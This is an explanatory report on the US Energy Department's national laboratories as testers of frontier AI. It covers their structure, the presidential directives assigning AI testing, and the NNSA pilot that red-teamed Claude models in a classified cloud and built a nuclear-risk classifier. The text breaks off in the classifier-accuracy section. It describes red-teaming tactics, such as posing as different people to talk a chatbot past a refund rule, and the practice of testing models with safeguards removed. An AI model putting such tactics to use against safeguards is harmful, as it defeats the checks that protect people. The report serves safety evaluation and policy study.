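# US Energy Department national laboratories as testers of frontier AI and performers of AI safety research

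## What the national laboratories are and what it means to test an AI model

The national laboratories of the US Department of Energy are 17 research institutions that grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some design nuclear weapons, others study particle physics, materials, energy or biology, and several run supercomputers. The Department now also puts them forward as testers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, revised May 2026) describes the Department as "leading the way" in adversarial testing of AI against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and against cyber threats to the power grid. The Commerce Department also has an AI testing centre, so this claim is partly about which arm of government should do the work.

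### Who owns the laboratories and who runs them

The Department oversees all 17 laboratories and funds most of their work, but outside contractors run 16 of them. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which Bureauify's *DOE National Laboratories* lists as the only one the government both owns and operates. The other 16 are federally funded research and development centers, a legal category for privately run institutions that do research government staff and ordinary contractors could not do as well. In a report for Congress, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, Gallo (2026) counts 41 such centers across the government.

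Under the usual arrangement, the management and operating contract, the government sets the research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor hires the staff and manages daily operations. Congress carried this model over from the Manhattan Project in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the Department of Energy Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. Contractors earn little directly from the arrangement, with an average fee below 3.5 percent of a laboratory's annual operating costs, according to the department's *Office of Laboratory Policy*. The government benefits mainly by being able to recruit staff more easily. Laboratory scientists are not federal employees, so many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to them. This matters in AI, where companies compete for the same specialists.

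Eight of the laboratories spent more than $1 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024, on Gallo's figures:

| Laboratory | Responsible office | Contractor | Federal R&D spending, FY2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | NNSA | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia (Honeywell) | $4.58 billion |
| Los Alamos | NNSA | Triad National Security | $3.92 billion |
| Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | Lawrence Livermore National Security | $2.19 billion |
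| Oak Ridge | Office of Science | UT-Battelle | $2.09 billion |
| Idaho | Office of Nuclear Energy | Battelle Energy Alliance | $1.59 billion |
| Pacific Northwest | Office of Science | Battelle Memorial Institute | $1.59 billion |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Office of Science | University of California | $1.14 billion |
| Argonne | Office of Science | UChicago Argonne | $1.08 billion |

NNSA is the National Nuclear Security Administration, the semi-autonomous part of the Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile and works against nuclear terrorism. Its three laboratories, usually called the weapons laboratories, accounted for about half of the $21.3 billion that the 16 contractor-run laboratories spent that year. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts of a weapon. Much of their work and many of their buildings and computer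 networks are secret.

Ten laboratories belong to the Department's Office of Science and mostly do open research. Argonne, near Chicago, is typical. It employs about 3,800 people, and its X-ray source, supercomputers and other shared facilities serve nearly 8,000 visiting researchers a year, according to the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*. The two groups' work overlaps, though. Oak Ridge began as part of the atomic bomb project, and it and Pacific Northwest still do a good deal of classified national-security work.

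Contractors tend to stay for a long time. Battelle has run Pacific Northwest under one contract since 1964. In November 2026 NNSA decided to keep Honeywell's subsidiary at Sandia for up to ten more years, to April 2037, without inviting other bids. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years* values the extension at roughly $63.55 billion. But a contractor can be replaced for poor performance. The Department brought in a new contractor at Los Alamos in 2018 after health and safety failures, although the University of California, part of the old management team, is also part of the new one.

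The laboratories' security record matters to anyone who would give them sensitive AI models. Two computer hard drives went missing at Los Alamos in 2000, and in 2004 mishandled classified data and a laser accident shut the laboratory for seven months at a cost of $370 million. Both episodes are old and neither involved AI, but they are a reason not to treat fences and security clearances as proof of good security.

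### How work reaches a laboratory

The Department's own budget funds most of the laboratories' work. Congress appropriates money, a programme office such as NNSA or the Office of Science assigns it, and the laboratory does the research as part of the Department's mission. A laboratory can use this money to test AI models without an outside customer, but it needs an office in the Department willing to fund the tests in place of something else.

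Another federal agency can also pay for a laboratory's work. The Department calls this a Strategic Partnership Project (formerly Work for Others). The federal acquisition rule *970.1707-3 Terms governing Strategic Partnership Projects* allows it only if the contractor's contract permits such work, the Department's appropriations do not directly fund it, and the sponsor reimburses the full cost. Two older conditions go back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Strategic Partnership Projects Policy in the Office of Science*, the conditions are that no private facility could do the job and that the work does not interfere with the Department's own mission. The Department's current order, *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), similarly opens the laboratories' special facilities and expertise to other agencies when private ones are inadequate.

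For AI testing, the full-cost rule probably matters most, because an agency with a small budget can be legally entitled to a laboratory's help and still be unable to afford much of it. There is also a soft limit on the volume of outside work. According to Gallo, the Department requires an in-depth review once such work exceeds 20 percent of an Office of Science laboratory's operating budget.

Companies can work with the national laboratories under three kinds of agreement, which the Department of Energy (2018) describes in a guide for businesses. A company that wants a technical service without joint research can sign a Strategic Partnership Project agreement and cover all the costs. An Agreement for Commercializing Technology also covers specialised services, but its terms are more flexible and closer to ordinary business practice. If the company and the laboratory intend to do research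 together, they sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, or CRADA.

The choice affects who pays and who owns the results. Idaho National Laboratory's *Quick Reference to Partnering* (2023) explains that a US company paying for a service with private money may own the resulting inventions, while the government keeps a licence to use them. The company must pay in full in advance or follow a payment plan that starts with a reserve covering at least 60 days of expected costs. In July 2026 the Department revised its rules for outside sponsors, in *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), so that its scrutiny varies with a project's risk and complexity. Projects with elevated risk factors still need the Department's review, and a test of a model's knowledge of weapons would very likely be one of them.

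Work for companies also raises a question of independence. Federal rules require these centers to act objectively, avoid organisational conflicts of interest and not use their privileged access to compete with private firms. Yet the AI companies whose models a laboratory might test are also its partners. The Department of Energy lists OpenAI, Google and xAI as partner organisations for the Genesis Mission, its programme to apply AI to science. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Partnership can give a laboratory closer access to a model, but a laboratory that depends on the model for its own research also has some reason to want the test to go well.

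CSIS is more worried about security. The classified weapons networks are not connected to outside networks, but AI work often happens in less restricted computing environments nearby. An intruder there who wanted only a company's trade secrets might obtain information close to the weapons programme, or the government might mistake commercial theft for spying on nuclear systems.

### What a test of an AI model consists of

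An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The tester gives the model tasks and scores the results against a rule fixed beforehand. For example, a tester might ask an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps without human prompting, to book a flight. The obvious score is whether the agent ends up with the right ticket. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, points out in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that this can miss a huge mistake along the way. An agent might buy three tickets and cancel two at the customer's expense. To catch that, the tester has to read the whole record of steps, which takes far more expert time than checking an answer.

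Red teaming is less structured. Experts probe a model by hand and try to draw out dangerous answers or failures that nobody thought to put on a test. A red teamer testing a shop's customer-service chatbot might pose as an angry customer, then as the manager, then as a software engineer, to try to talk it into a refund that the shop does not allow. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows much less, because a cleverer or more patient attacker might still get through.

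Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other sources available. To measure it for bicycle repair, for example, a tester could give two groups of beginners the same broken bicycles, one group with the model and the other with only a search engine and a manual, and count how many each group fixes. If 14 of 20 beginners succeed with the model and 11 of 20 without it, the uplift is three more successes in twenty, a difference that could easily be luck in groups that small. A model may score well on an exam about bicycles and still provide no uplift if the manual was already good enough. In weapons testing, the same distinction separates fluent answers that add danger from those that only repeat public information.

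Safeguards are measures that limit misuse: training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. An AI homework tutor that explains algebra but refuses to write a pupil's essay has a safeguard.

Evaluators often ask for a version of the model with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a tester asks the ordinary version of the tutor to write an essay, it will refuse, and the tester won't learn whether it can write a good one. That ability still matters because users find ways around refusals, the company may loosen its filters later, and a thief could retrain a stolen model. So a thorough tester runs the modified version to learn what the model can do and the normal version to learn how well the safeguards hold. This requires the company to hand over a more dangerous version of its product, or at least let outsiders use it, so the tester's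 own security matters too.

### Restricted Data

For nuclear weapons, the law is a further obstacle. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category. Unlike most secrets, which an official must decide to classify, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had written it without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never finally settled how far the doctrine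 reaches. Under the Act's definition, a chatbot's correct answer about weapon design could also be Restricted Data.

Access depends on a special clearance. The Department grants its own kinds, and the higher one, the Q clearance, covers secret and top secret Restricted Data. A top secret clearance from another civilian agency does not by itself give access to that data (the Defense Department has its own route under the Act). A person also needs a work-related reason to see the particular information, and a room and computer network approved for it.

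An agency without classified nuclear information and clearances has difficulty at each stage of realistically testing what an AI model knows about nuclear weapons. To write good questions, a tester has to know which steps in weapon design are hard and which published accounts are wrong. Questions drawn from public sources mostly measure how much of that material the model has learned. To grade the answers, the tester has to know the correct ones, or it can't tell a confident error from a real secret. The scores can also be sensitive, because marking one answer right and another wrong may reveal a classified fact to anyone who sees the answers and their marks.

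An outside agency without cleared staff can still usefully test a model on textbook nuclear physics, or on whether it refuses plainly malicious requests. Many specialists also regard getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium as the hardest part of making a bomb, and a model's help with that could involve smuggling or fraud more than secret physics. But only people with access to Restricted Data can reliably judge whether a model's weapon design would work.

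### CAISI, the Commerce Department's tester

The Commerce Department's centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency best known for measurement and technical standards. The centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI is still the more familiar abbreviation.

 

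The order applies the new term to the same systems that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

CAISI is industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates American and foreign models, and works on measurement methods and security guidelines with the rest of NIST. NIST's current page on it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes its task as leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. The page gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not nuclear weapons, and lists the Department of Energy among the agencies CAISI coordinates with.

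Since November 2024 the centre has also chaired the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group for joint research and testing. Its founding members included the Department of Energy and ten of the national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its subjects have included radiological and nuclear security from the start. CAISI is much smaller than its partners. The Associated Press gives its allocation as $10 million a year, about a quarter of what Ames, the smallest of the Department's contractor-run laboratories, spent on federal research in 2024.

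### The Department's claim

The Department's case for a leading role in AI testing rests on four assets. Its nuclear knowledge is the most distinctive, because the law keeps most other testers from having access to it. Its cleared staff and secure facilities would let the laboratories handle dangerous questions and answers and, if a company agrees, a model without its safeguards, though intelligence and defence agencies also have such people and buildings. Its supercomputers could run models and large batches of tests if the Department sets aside time on machines that scientists already use for other work. Its scientists include chemists, biologists and power-grid security specialists as well as weapons designers, and their value to a test depends on whether they know more about the danger in question than the experts CAISI or a company could hire.

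## Which agencies the White House has ordered to test AI models

An agency gets the job of testing AI models from Congress, through a law, or from the President, through an executive order or national security memorandum. A presidential directive binds agencies but cannot fund the work, and the next president can cancel it. In July 2026 Congress was still debating whether to require any testing of AI models before release. The Energy Department's official role in AI testing has therefore rested mostly on presidential directives, and it has changed a great deal since 2023.

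### Executive Order 14110, October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. In section 4.1(b), he gave the Energy Secretary 270 days to plan a set of AI evaluation tools and testbeds, which are facilities equipped for rigorous, repeatable tests. The Secretary then had to carry out the plan as far as the law and available funding allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model's output could pose a nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threat. Biden also wanted the tools to anticipate what AI systems would soon be able to do.

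President Biden gave the Energy Department the task of building testing tools, but no right to see any company's model. No president has publicly given it a broader testing task since. Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report the results of their red-team tests to it. He did so under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government place demands on industry. No later directive places a comparable duty on developers.

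President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### National Security Memorandum 25, October 2024

The White House divided the work most clearly on 24 October 2024, a year after the first order, when Biden signed Memorandum 25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It made CAISI, then still called the AI Safety Institute, the companies' main contact and the lead for unclassified testing of commercial models before release. That testing would cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own, but section 3.3(c) gave the Energy Department the lead on nuclear risk. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence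 and cybersecurity agency, would run classified tests of models' ability to help with cyberattacks.

In Section 3.3(f)(iii), Biden told the Department, acting mainly through NNSA, to "seek to develop" within 120 days the capability to test models rapidly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. NNSA had to be able to run both classified and unclassified tests and to use Restricted Data in them. It also had to write automated evaluations, keep them up to date, and build an interface for human experts to red-team models.

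The last part of the task was to establish a legal and technical route for moving models quickly and safely into NNSA's facilities. The route had to work for the government's own models, companies' proprietary models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This may have been the hardest part, since a company that hands over a proprietary model gives up some control of its most valuable product.

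Two further deadlines followed:

- Within 180 days the Department had to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model, each no more than 30 days after NNSA received the model at the right classification level. The testers had to try the model as it came and also, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected material) that might make it more capable.
- Within 270 days, and every year after that, the Department had to send the President an assessment that summarised the results, recommended any corrective action and judged whether the test methods were good enough.

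Biden did not require the Department to publish those assessments, and he did not require companies to take part. The 30-day period began only once NNSA had a model, so it never began for a developer that did not supply one.

Although the Department led on nuclear risk, it was not the companies' main contact on that subject. Agencies had to share their test results with CAISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, CAISI would normally tell the developer.

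The Department had a smaller role on chemical and biological weapons. It had to join CAISI and the Department of Homeland Security in writing a roadmap for classified evaluations, and set up a pilot project with the staff and secure facilities to run them. Biden also told the Department and seven other agencies to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness, including interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

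*DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), a press release the Department of Energy issued the next day, overstated the Department's role. It said the Department would lead the effort to speed up permits for AI infrastructure, but Biden had given that job to the office of the White House Chief of Staff, with the Department helping to coordinate. The release was right about the Department's lead role on nuclear matters, the part of its claim with the firmest basis in a presidential text.

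Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, so all of its nuclear deadlines fell to the Trump administration, the first on 21 February 2025. Biden had written the memorandum to fulfil a clause of Executive Order 14110, but the revocation of that order did not cancel the memorandum. The Department formally kept its nuclear assignment for more than sixteen months after the revocation.

### The AI Action Plan, July 2025

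Trump's own policy on evaluations first appeared in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan recommends actions for agencies to carry out under their existing authority. It has CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with developers and with agencies that have expertise in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. According to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, CAISI should conduct the evaluations together with the national security agencies and research institutions.

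Read literally, this also put CAISI in charge of nuclear evaluation, which Memorandum 25 still reserved for the Department. The conflict was probably smaller in practice. A month earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had limited the centre to unclassified evaluations, according to the House Science Committee (2026). CAISI could coordinate the testing programme while NNSA carried out the nuclear tests.

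The plan gave the Department a role in the science of evaluation, alongside NIST and the National Science Foundation, and recommended that the Department and the Foundation invest in testbeds. Biden's 2023 testbeds were meant to detect threats, whereas the Action Plan's are for researchers to try out AI products in fields such as farming, transport and health care. Another law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, also lists the Department among the agencies that should assess foreign frontier AI projects.

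### Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026

In the first week of June 2026, Trump signed two directives three days apart that together replaced most of this arrangement. The first was Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which deals almost entirely with cyberattacks.

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Defense was to act through the NSA, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting others in the Defense Department,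 the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA.

Commerce has a smaller role than before. The three departments must consult its Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, but he does not decide anything. Trump did not name the Energy Secretary, so the Energy Department can take part only under a general phrase about coordinating with other agencies "as appropriate". Even in the energy sector, Trump gave CISA the job of helping local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order therefore does not support the Energy Department's claim to lead the testing of AI against cyber threats to the power grid.

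The order also called for a voluntary framework for developers, which the agencies finished in August 2026. Trump had already set its outline. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The government must protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff. Trump also specified that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

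Outsiders cannot check the threshold that determines which models the review covers, because the benchmarking is classified. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that large developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmarks. This work gives the laboratories their best chance of a role, because several employ cybersecurity specialists, but an agency that wanted their help would probably have to pay for it.

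The NSA director can designate a model only for its cyber capabilities, so a model with extensive knowledge of nuclear weapon design but mediocre hacking ability would fall outside the framework. This gap may rarely matter for the largest American developers, because the most capable general-purpose models tend to be strong at both. It matters more for specialised scientific models.

### NSPM-11, 5 June 2026

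Three days later Trump signed a new memorandum. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. This revoked the 120-day instruction to NNSA, the requirements for 30-day evaluations and an annual assessment for the President, and the Department's lead on nuclear risk. It also revoked CAISI's presidential designation as the companies' main contact.

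Memorandum 25 covered both the dangers of commercial models and the government's own use of AI. Its replacement, NSPM-11, is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster, and Trump justified it by complaining that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy". Its public text does not contain the word "nuclear" or mention the Commerce Department, which is not among the addressees.

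The Energy Secretary is an addressee, and has several tasks:

- He must work through the Genesis Mission to develop ways of applying AI to national-security missions.
- Together with the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director, he must form partnerships with willing companies to help secure their most advanced AI. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises.
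- He helps to prepare a roadmap for giving the national security agencies enough computing power. The roadmap should include an "AI test range", which the memorandum does not define.
- He helps to set up shared exchanges of data and models across secure networks.

The red-team partnerships look closest to the old assignment, but Trump asked for them to protect American AI companies, including from distillation attacks, in which a rival copies a model by training another one on its answers. These exercises test whether someone can steal or subvert a model. The wording is loose enough to also cover tests of whether a model helps people build weapons, but Trump did not ask for those.

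The test range is a weaker commitment than it sounds. The President's science adviser and the budget director lead the roadmap and must coordinate with four officials, including the Energy Secretary. The plan also depends on Congress providing money. A laboratory with a large computer and a secure site would be an obvious place for the range, but so would a military base.

Trump assigned the writing of standard test methods to agencies other than the Energy Department. Under section 5(f), the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit methods for testing and verifying AI for national-security use. The Energy Secretary has no part in that task, but he has a secondary role in a joint strategy for managing AI risks. His exclusion matters less than it first appears, because methods for checking that a military AI system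 works reliably would not show NNSA how to recognise a correct answer about weapon design.

One provision of NSPM-11 helps the laboratories do safety research. It directs agencies in general to prioritize research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, if funding allows. This list is narrower than Biden's, which included privacy and civil liberties, but it covers much of what the laboratories would want to study.

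### Orders since June 2026

No later directive known by early December 2026 returns the nuclear assignment to the Department or gives it to anyone else. Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, which introduced the official term "Super Intelligence", changed no statute and imposed no obligations on companies, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The same day, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.

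On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Neither account mentions anyone from the Energy Department.

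The Force coordinates policy and so far does not test models. Clayton said it would have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. It will also review how the government learns of breaches and other AI incidents. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* points out that Trump's announcement did not describe the Force's authority or oversight duties. Still, the Force's chairman is one of the officials whom NSPM-11 made responsible for test methods, so its recommendations may well favour the intelligence agencies.

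The accord points towards private testers. On 3 December officials from the Force met the signatories, who agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the dates the White House announced involves a government laboratory. An ordinary auditor could check whether a company's monitoring works, but could not lawfully see the Restricted Data needed to judge what a model knows about weapon design.

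The table sets out the directives as they stood in early December 2026.

| Directive | What it covers | Lead on testing | The Department's role | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy threats | The Department for these tools; Commerce for company reports | Build evaluation tools and testbeds | No, revoked January 2025 |
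| Memorandum 25 (October 2024), nuclear | Nuclear and radiological risks | The Department, through NNSA | Classified and unclassified tests, annual assessment | No, rescinded June 2026 |
| Memorandum 25, other risks | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, autonomous models | CAISI for unclassified tests; NSA for classified cyber tests | Joint roadmap and pilot for classified chemical and biological tests | No, rescinded June 2026 |
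| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | National-security risks of frontier models | CAISI | Expertise, evaluation science, testbeds | Still policy, but not binding |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Advanced cyber capabilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA; NSA director designates models | Not named | Yes |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | AI for national-security use; security of AI companies | NSA and Director of National Intelligence for test methods | Red-team partnerships, Genesis work, part of the computing roadmap | Yes, with a classified annex |

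### What authority remains for nuclear testing

NNSA can probably still test AI models for nuclear risks. NSPM-11 leaves agencies' statutory authority intact, and the Department's nuclear authority comes from statutes. The Atomic Energy Act gives the Department the main responsibility for protecting Restricted Data and allows it to do nuclear research. The law that created NNSA gives it the missions of reducing the danger from weapons of mass destruction and promoting nonproliferation. Testing whether a chatbot can help someone build a nuclear weapon fits easily within those missions.

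Cancelling an instruction to an agency does not cancel its contracts, so existing agreements also survive. A laboratory can still test a company's model under a research agreement or a paid project, and NNSA can still work with developers that want its help. The TRAINS Taskforce, the interagency testing group that CAISI chairs, predates the June 2026 directives, and its founding announcement did not depend on Memorandum 25 alone.

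The public record no longer contains an order requiring the Department to test AI models for nuclear risks. Officials who want money for the tests can no longer cite a presidential deadline and must defend the work against everything else in NNSA's budget. Agencies are also no longer required to share their results with CAISI, so sharing depends on their own arrangements. The statutes give the Department no general power to require a company to supply a model. The Atomic Energy Act lets the government prosecute people who disclose Restricted Data, or ask a court to stop them, but the government would first need to know about the danger, which the tests are meant to identify.

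Even this is uncertain, because Trump promised a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, to deal with "sensitive national security issues". Testing AI models for nuclear risks is an obvious candidate. The annex may repeat the old assignment to NNSA, give it to the NSA or leave it out. Memorandum 25 also had a classified annex, yet Biden put the nuclear assignment in the public text, where companies could read it and Congress could ask about it in open hearings. Its omission from the public text of NSPM-11 is therefore evidence that the White House no longer gives the assignment the same priority, but the evidence is weak because there is little in the new memorandum about the dangers of commercial models in any field.

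## How nuclear specialists test AI models in classified settings

In April 2024, NNSA staff began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial AI model made by Anthropic. President Biden did not instruct the agency to test such models until that October, so the partnership began voluntarily and did not depend on the mandate that Trump rescinded in June 2026. The partnership is the best-documented case of classified nuclear testing of a commercial model, although most of the public record is what Anthropic has chosen to publish.

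### A pilot in a top secret cloud

Anthropic first described the work in November 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA staff were testing whether people could misuse the company's models for purposes such as developing a weapon. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud computing business. Anthropic believes this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

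The tests needed a classified setting because the questions can be as sensitive as the answers. If a weapons specialist questioned the public version of Claude, the text would pass through the servers of a company where most staff have no clearance. Even a list of the topics NNSA kept returning to might show an outsider which steps in making a weapon are hard. In a classified cloud, the government can control who sees the questions and answers.

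Anthropic has described the environment only as top secret or secure. A system approved for top secret information is not automatically approved for Restricted Data, so it is unclear whether the testers could enter Restricted Data. If they could not, they could still have judged the model's answers from their own knowledge, but they could not have given it a correct secret fact to see how it responded.

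Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published a transcript or described a session. A session probably resembles an interview, in which a specialist asks a question, follows up on vague answers, rephrases the question if the model refuses, and then judges whether the answer is true and whether it goes beyond public sources. Marina Favaro, who led national security policy at Anthropic, explained the partnership by saying the federal government has expertise that companies lack. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that her agency was "uniquely situated" to do such evaluations.

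The pilot ran until February 2025 and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. The public could therefore use that model while NNSA was still testing it. Models did not have to pass the pilot's tests before release, so if the testers had found something alarming, Anthropic would have had to change a product already in use.

Anthropic told Axios that the red teaming started in April 2024, but in the 2025 document accompanying its Claude Opus 4.5 model it dated the "formal partnership" to February 2024. Both dates could be right if the two sides signed an agreement in February and needed two months to move the model into the classified cloud.

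### What the company learns and what the public does not

With each major model, AI companies usually publish a system card, a long document on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, Anthropic gave nuclear and radiological risks a single paragraph. The company runs no internal evaluations of those risks and relies on NNSA for them. It receives only "high-level metrics and guidance" from the agency and does not publish the results.

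Anthropic does not know in detail what answers its own model gave the testers. Engineers normally start from examples of a fault when they want to correct it, but here the examples may be secret. A company might learn that a model did worse than its predecessor in some broad area without learning which answers caused the concern.

The arrangement also makes Anthropic's public conclusions about nuclear weapons harder to check. At the time, the company had two thresholds for weapons of mass destruction. A model crossed the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It crossed the higher one if it could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources. Anthropic judged that its models were "significantly far away" from the higher threshold, which covered nuclear,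 biological and chemical weapons. The card gives detailed evidence for biology. On one virology test, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.48, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. The card also gives the question format, the test's threshold and earlier models' scores. For nuclear weapons, readers have only Anthropic's account, which is based solely on NNSA's summary.

The public does not know what NNSA asks, how it marks the answers or what score it would consider worrying. Anthropic has not said how many specialists took part, or whether they had a version of Claude without its safeguards. That last omission is serious because the version with safeguards may have refused to answer. Anthropic also wrote in general terms that NNSA evaluates "our AI models", so the card does not establish that NNSA tested Claude Opus 4.5 itself before its release.

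Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since scored questions can reveal classified facts. But publishing the number of testers, the model version and the test date would reveal almost nothing about weapons. A simple verdict on each model is harder to publish, because if NNSA announced every clean result, its silence about a later model would suggest that the model might help someone build a weapon. Never commenting avoids this problem, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

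### From red teaming to a classifier

After about a year of red teaming, the partners built a classifier as a safeguard. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter does. This one separates conversations with Claude that suggest someone is trying to develop a nuclear weapon from ordinary discussion of reactors, medicine or policy. Anthropic explained the method in a technical post in August 2025.

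NNSA's red teamers had learned what worrying exchanges look like, but much of what they knew was classified and could not be shared with Anthropic. Anthropic had the engineers and the conversations, but could not hand over the conversations because it had promised its users privacy. According to Anthropic, these limits on sharing were harder to solve than any of the technical problems.

Their solution had four steps:

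1. NNSA wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that distinguish a concerning conversation from a harmless one. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the document with Anthropic's team.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.
3. Starting from example prompts that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic test prompts, some concerning and some harmless. No real user had written any of them, so the company could share them freely.
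4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked that the scores matched the right labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and the two sides repeated the cycle.

NNSA's list of warning signs turned a year of classified testing into guidance that people without clearances could use. This was possible because a sign of danger need not reveal the secret that makes it dangerous. Some of the specialists' knowledge must still have been lost, since NNSA presumably left out any sign it could not describe without giving away a secret. Those may be some of the most telling signs.

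NNSA's check is also limited because the agency supplied the indicators and example prompts and then confirmed the labels. The test measures how well the classifier reproduces NNSA's judgement on the kinds of conversation the agency had thought of, so it can't reveal a route to a weapon that the agency left out. NNSA is probably better placed than anyone else to write the list of indicators, but no independent expert has publicly reviewed it.

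### What 96 percent accuracy means

Anthropic reported that, in tests on synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, flagged no harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. The text of Anthropic's post gives no counts, but FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test set had more than 300 prompts.

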